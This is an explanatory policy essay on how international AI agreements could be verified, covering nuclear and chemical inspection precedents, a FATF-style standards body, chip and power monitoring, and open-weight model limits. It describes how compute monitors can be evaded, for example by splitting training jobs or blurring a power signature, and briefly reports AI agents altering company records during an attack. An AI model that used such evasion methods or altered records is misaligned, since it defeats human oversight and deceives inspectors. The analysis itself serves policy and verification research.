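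Nuclear inspection goes further. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples that can reveal undeclared work. If the measurements don't match the declaration, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council. The agency carries out about 3,000 inspections and similar checks a year and spends roughly €150 million on them.

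In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Inspections only partly explain the lower number, since alliances and American pressure also dissuaded several governments from acquiring them.

Nuclear inspectors also missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme in the 1980s. Part of it was at a site they visited regularly, but they checked only the material Iraq had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency discovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War and then gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them. Detecting a violation was not enough to stop North Korea. Inspectors found in 1992 that the government's figures were false, but the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

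The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a similar record. By July 2023, its inspectors had watched countries destroy all 72,304 tonnes of the chemical weapons they had declared. But Syria held back some of its weapons when it joined in 2013, and its forces used sarin in 2017. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of a suspected site in another country, yet none has.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia admitted to the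 programme in 1992. Countries negotiated for years over adding inspections to the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft agreement.

Training a frontier model takes a large, conspicuous industrial site, as enriching uranium does. But a finished model is more like a pathogen, because it is small and easy to hide and copy.

### Robert Trager's proposal

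In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford University, proposed a standards body for AI modelled mainly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). He thinks a binding treaty between the United States and China is unlikely for now, but that governments could set up this body within months.

Countries would found the body with a declaration at a summit or ministerial meeting. Members would then agree on safety standards and put them into national law. The standards might forbid models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, require outside testing and monitoring, and allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision and only if people can stop it. Trager wants the body to revise its rules quickly, as FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September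 2001 attacks.

The body would review countries, not companies. Reviewers could read the law to find out whether American companies must report AI incidents, without visiting California. The body would certify countries that met the standards and name those that didn't.

Members would use trade to punish a country that didn't comply. They could refuse AI products whose supply chain ran through that country, and stop selling it advanced chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. The Netherlands could hold back the machines that print advanced chips, Germany the optical equipment, South Korea the memory, and Japan and Taiwan the materials. Countries that complied would get better access to models and computing.

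The scheme would be stronger if countries had to apply the import and export restrictions themselves to be certified, as Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) suggested. A government that kept selling chips to a country that had failed certification would then risk losing its own certificate.

Companies that rent out computing power would do the work that banks do for FATF. They would look for signs of forbidden activity on their machines and report it, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's summary of the article. Since every member would impose the same duty, providers would not have to fear losing customers to laxer competitors. Trager also suggests that the body could later build a global register of computing power.

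### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

A reviewer can easily read a country's AI laws, but those laws don't show whether anyone is training a model in secret. FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, has the same difficulty, so its reviewers also judge whether authorities enforce the rules, using evidence such as prosecutions, seizures and reports from thousands of banks. A reviewer of AI safety rules would have perhaps only a dozen companies to ask about. If a country reported no violations, the reviewer might not be able to tell whether its developers were careful or its regulator was incompetent.

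A bank is also a separate business from the criminal who wants to use it. Some frontier developers rent their computers, but Google and Meta train models in data centres they own, so no outside provider could report them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing to developers in which they have invested billions of dollars, so they would sometimes have to report a customer whose success earns them money.

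Listing works best on countries that depend on the rest of the world. The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computers, would be hard to punish. The Netherlands and Taiwan seem very unlikely to refuse to supply American companies, because the Dutch machines contain American parts, which gives Washington its own control over their export, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. China already cannot buy the most advanced Dutch machines or the best American chips, so threatening to withhold them would have little effect, and offering to restore some access would work better.

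Trager would give both countries permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, with no exemption from the rules. That might persuade them to join, but each could then block its own listing. FATF has never put either country on its grey list, although in 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade because it let people hide who owned a company. FATF suspended Russia in 2023 but has not blacklisted it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

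Chatham House, a British think tank, doubts that the United States or China would currently accept enforceable rules. It argues that the United States has no reason to restrain its industry by treaty when it could do so by national law, and that China cannot let outsiders see confidential parameters and training processes. Confidentiality is a much bigger problem for inspectors than for Trager's reviewers, who would mostly read public documents.

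Trager accepts that the body he proposes could not stop a secret government programme without chip tracking and on-site inspections. He thinks it would still be worth having even if the United States and China did not join, because American and Chinese companies would want to keep their customers and suppliers in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf. This is plausible for ordinary commercial models, but much less so for a model that a government builds only for its own use.

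### Would trade penalties be large enough?

The best precedent for trade penalties is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. It barred members from trading the restricted chemicals with countries outside the agreement, so staying out meant losing both customers and suppliers. Every country eventually joined. But the protocol was unusually easy to accept because chemical companies soon had affordable substitutes to sell, whereas there is no substitute for frontier AI.

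*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that an international agency inspect each country's system of regulation, and that only countries that pass be allowed to import the most advanced chips. This is stricter than Trager's plan because it would include audits of data centres as well as laws.

American restrictions on chip sales to China show what such a penalty can do. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, calls them fairly successful and cites a Reuters report that tighter controls were slowing Chinese developers within weeks. The column also describes Chinese companies getting round the restrictions by using advanced chips in data centres abroad. Some of their engineers carried hard drives full of training data through airports in South-East Asia. American policy deliberately left this workaround legal, partly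 because it kept Chinese customers away from Chinese chipmakers.

A penalty deters cheating only if

q × P > G

where q is the chance of getting caught, P is the cost of the penalty and G is the gain from cheating. If a country expected to gain $100 billion and had a one in four chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $400 billion. Better inspection is therefore a substitute for harsher punishment. At a 90% chance of detection, a penalty of a little over $111 billion would be enough.

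The inequality also implies that trade penalties would fail against a government that expected a secret lead in AI to give it lasting military dominance. Such a government would see G as enormous, and no realistic embargo would outweigh it. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) suggests reducing the gain by having the two countries agree on early signs of danger, such as a sharp rise in how much research AI does by itself, and slow down when they appear. Each would give up a few months of progress at a time instead of the whole race. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and the consequences serious enough that complying becomes the better strategy.

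### What inspectors could learn from computers

Detecting cheating depends largely on chips, because a developer can hide a plan or a file far more easily than a building full of hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or restrict AI and rates how ready each one is. The table covers the main ones and also draws on other research.

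| What inspectors check | What it reveals | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Who bought new AI chips | Smuggled chips, and those sold before tracking began | Analysis of trade data works now; a register of chips could follow soon |
| Cloud records | Which customers rent enough chips to train a large model | Companies that own their data centres; work split among providers | Ready |
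| Power use | Where large data centres are, and perhaps whether they are training a model | Small sites, and what a model is learning | Ready for finding large sites; early research on recognising training |
| Data centres, in person | Whether the chips and the work match what the owner declared | Sites that inspectors don't know about, and what happens between visits | Ready, if governments agree |
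| Features built into chips | Where a chip is, how much it has computed and perhaps what it ran | Older chips, and chips that somebody has altered | Location checks soon; the rest needs years of research |

#### Chip sales

Making an advanced AI chip requires equipment and parts that very few companies can supply. One Dutch company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, three companies make the necessary memory, and one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced processors. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where each sensitive product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Because so few companies are involved, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres.

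Tracking new chips does not cover those already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding hidden chips is the part of verification that would fail first. It cites Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could name the company that owned 15.7 million of them (78%), but had located the data centres for only 15%. It looked only for large sites and used only public information, so an intelligence agency would do better.

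Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 of these chips would take over nine months to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but about a month to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A country could therefore use a data centre that satellites might miss to train a model that the EU presumes to be a systemic risk.

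It could also get the chips illegally. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could reach California's threshold in about three weeks. A satellite could find a site that large, but it might miss a dozen smaller ones.

#### Cloud records

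Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. A regulator could require them to report any customer who approached a set limit. Ansari notes that a customer can avoid this by splitting the work. An American research group calculated that the developers of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, could have disguised its training as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Providers could add such jobs together if they shared their records, but they would also reveal information about their customers to competitors.

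Splitting a training run across locations used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. Newer methods need much less communication. In one run spread over several continents, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The models trained this way so far are small, with about 10 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the method can work for frontier models.

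#### Power use

A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and Scher and colleagues point out that satellites can see such a centre's power lines and waste heat. They also propose that inspectors visit aluminium smelters, which need similar power lines, in case someone has turned one into a secret data centre.

Measuring a site's power use more closely might show what its computers are doing. In most large training runs, all the chips calculate at once, then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. This rhythm is absent when chips are answering users' questions. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting it with a meter clamped to the site's incoming cable, where the owner can't tamper with it.

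In simulations, the method detected nearly every run that the owner did not try to hide. An owner could blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step, but the method still caught most such runs within a day. Hiding a run also meant that the model needed two to four times as much computation to learn equally well. As recently as April, Ansari had found no published study that measured false alarms for this kind of detection. At the false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues allowed, a system watching 1,000 data centres would wrongly flag about one a day, which inspectors could probably handle.

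Nobody has tested the method on a real data centre. Other machines with a regular cycle can also trigger it, and it might miss a developer that trained without the common rhythm.

#### Inspections in person

Inspectors can count chips, check the count against sales records and ask staff what they are working on. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could also use AI agents to search a company's records for signs of a violation, and that simple methods like these would make a secret training run very hard to hide.

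This is convincing for a site that inspectors know about and can enter freely, but it provides little evidence about other sites, as Iraq showed. Company records are also weaker evidence when AI agents can alter them, as some of OpenAI's agents did during the attack on Hugging Face.

#### Features built into chips

A trusted computer could help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. A few dozen trusted computers around the world could do this at an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years. The method can confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner says, but it can't locate a chip that doesn't answer.

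Other features would do more, such as letting a chip count its own operations, keep a tamper-resistant record of what it ran, or stop working unless regulators renewed its licence. No working prototype of an operation counter exists, according to the research Ansari reviewed. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these features, and it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If the companies started now, inspectors could begin relying on the features sometime between 2032 and 2034.

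Many governments would refuse a chip that foreigners could switch off. One proposal would require several governments to agree before anyone could switch a chip off. Ansari thinks chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces an inspector can find. The IAEA's seals work the same way.

### Several weak checks together

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) recommends combining six methods that fail for different reasons. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The human methods are nearly ready, but the technical ones need a lot more research, and until then a determined government could probably get round them.

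If each method had a 30% chance of exposing a secret programme and all six worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 88%. With the three human methods alone, it would be 66%. Real methods are not fully independent, because a government that frightens its scientists into silence weakens both interviews and whistleblowing. Still, a frightened scientist did expose the Soviet programme, 14 years after the treaty came into force.

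Most of this research is about finding undeclared training, which is only part of what a minimum standard needs. A government might declare every training run honestly and still let a company skip testing its models for biological weapons risks. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to be able to confirm that a company tested the same model it later released, and that the results are genuine, without seeing the model's parameters. This might answer China's objection to outside access, but the technology isn't ready. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are more confident that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier AI.

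For now, governments could check each other's laws, track most new chips and inspect the large data centres they know about. These checks would probably catch a company that broke the rules without its government's help, but a powerful government would have a good chance of cheating undetected, especially with a small project.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can see when a company has published a model's parameters, so detecting it takes no inspector, but publication is hard to undo. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the parameters of its model LLaMA. Within about a week somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network, and although Meta asked websites to remove the copies, people could still get them.

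Withholding chips hardly helps, since using a model takes far less computing than training it. One server with eight advanced chips can run DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model from 2025. Pyzyk (2026) argues in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI* that controls on computing can limit who develops the most advanced AI but do little to contain AI that has already spread. Member countries in Trager's proposal could stop selling their best models to a country that fails to meet the standards, but they couldn't withhold a model that its citizens can download.

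A standard could deal with open-weight models in three ways, and they can work together.

#### Testing before release

Developers already test models before publishing them, but an open-weight model needs a tougher test. Anyone can train it further, so testers have to find out what it could do after an attacker has removed its safeguards and taught it more. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, and concluded that the model still fell short of the company's "high" risk level.

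This is a sensible requirement for every developer, and it costs little compared with training. But it can't account for methods that nobody has invented yet, and an open model stays available while people find better ways to use it.

Developers can also try to make the model harder to misuse. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Britain's AI Security Institute removed texts about biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted further training on 300 million tokens of such text. But it could still use dangerous information included in a question or found through an internet search.

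#### A limit on what developers may release

Governments could forbid the release of any model above a certain level of danger. The limit might be fixed, for example ruling out any model that substantially helps novices make a virus, or relative, allowing any model that is no more dangerous than those already free to download.

A relative limit is fairer to developers, but like the EU Code's exemption from its security rules, it can only loosen, because one careless release anywhere would permanently raise the limit for everyone. A fixed limit avoids this problem, but a company that obeys it will lose users to one that doesn't.

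Either limit would depend heavily on China's agreement. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) see the spread of cheap Chinese open-weight models as a security risk. They also worry that Chinese technical standards will spread with the models, which is more a commercial and political concern than a safety one. The Chinese government would be less willing to accept a limit if it suspected that this concern was behind it.

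#### Defences against misuse

The third option is to assume that dangerous models will become available and prepare for them. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the checking software no longer recognised them. The team and the software's makers then improved it to catch about 97% of the designs most likely to work. An attacker can still keep trying designs until one gets through, and some suppliers don't check orders at all.

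Defences are more useful when open models lag behind closed ones, because companies can first use the closed models to find and repair their own weaknesses. A standard could guarantee this lag by requiring developers to wait before publishing open models.

#### The case for openness

People who favour open-weight models argue that restrictions would give a few companies and governments too much power. The American government was able to halt two of Anthropic's models in June, but it could not have stopped people from running their own copies of an open model. Openness also lets outside researchers study a model without the developer's permission, and it helps defenders, as it did when Hugging Face investigated its attackers. According to a column in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, China's emphasis on open models also makes AI easier for developing countries to use.

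They also say that critics should count only the risk that an open model adds beyond what people can already find online or do with other tools. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department applied this test and concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open-weight models. It recommended that the government keep watching for signs that this had changed.

The argument is right about most open models, which are far from able to guide someone through making a virus. A good limit would not restrict them. The argument is much weaker for a model that can give that guidance, because students and clinics can get nearly all the same benefits from a slightly less capable one.

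In doubtful cases, a regulator also has a reason to wait for better evidence, because it can permit a release later but can never undo one. But this reason applies to every open-weight model, so a regulator who relied on it alone would never approve any of them.
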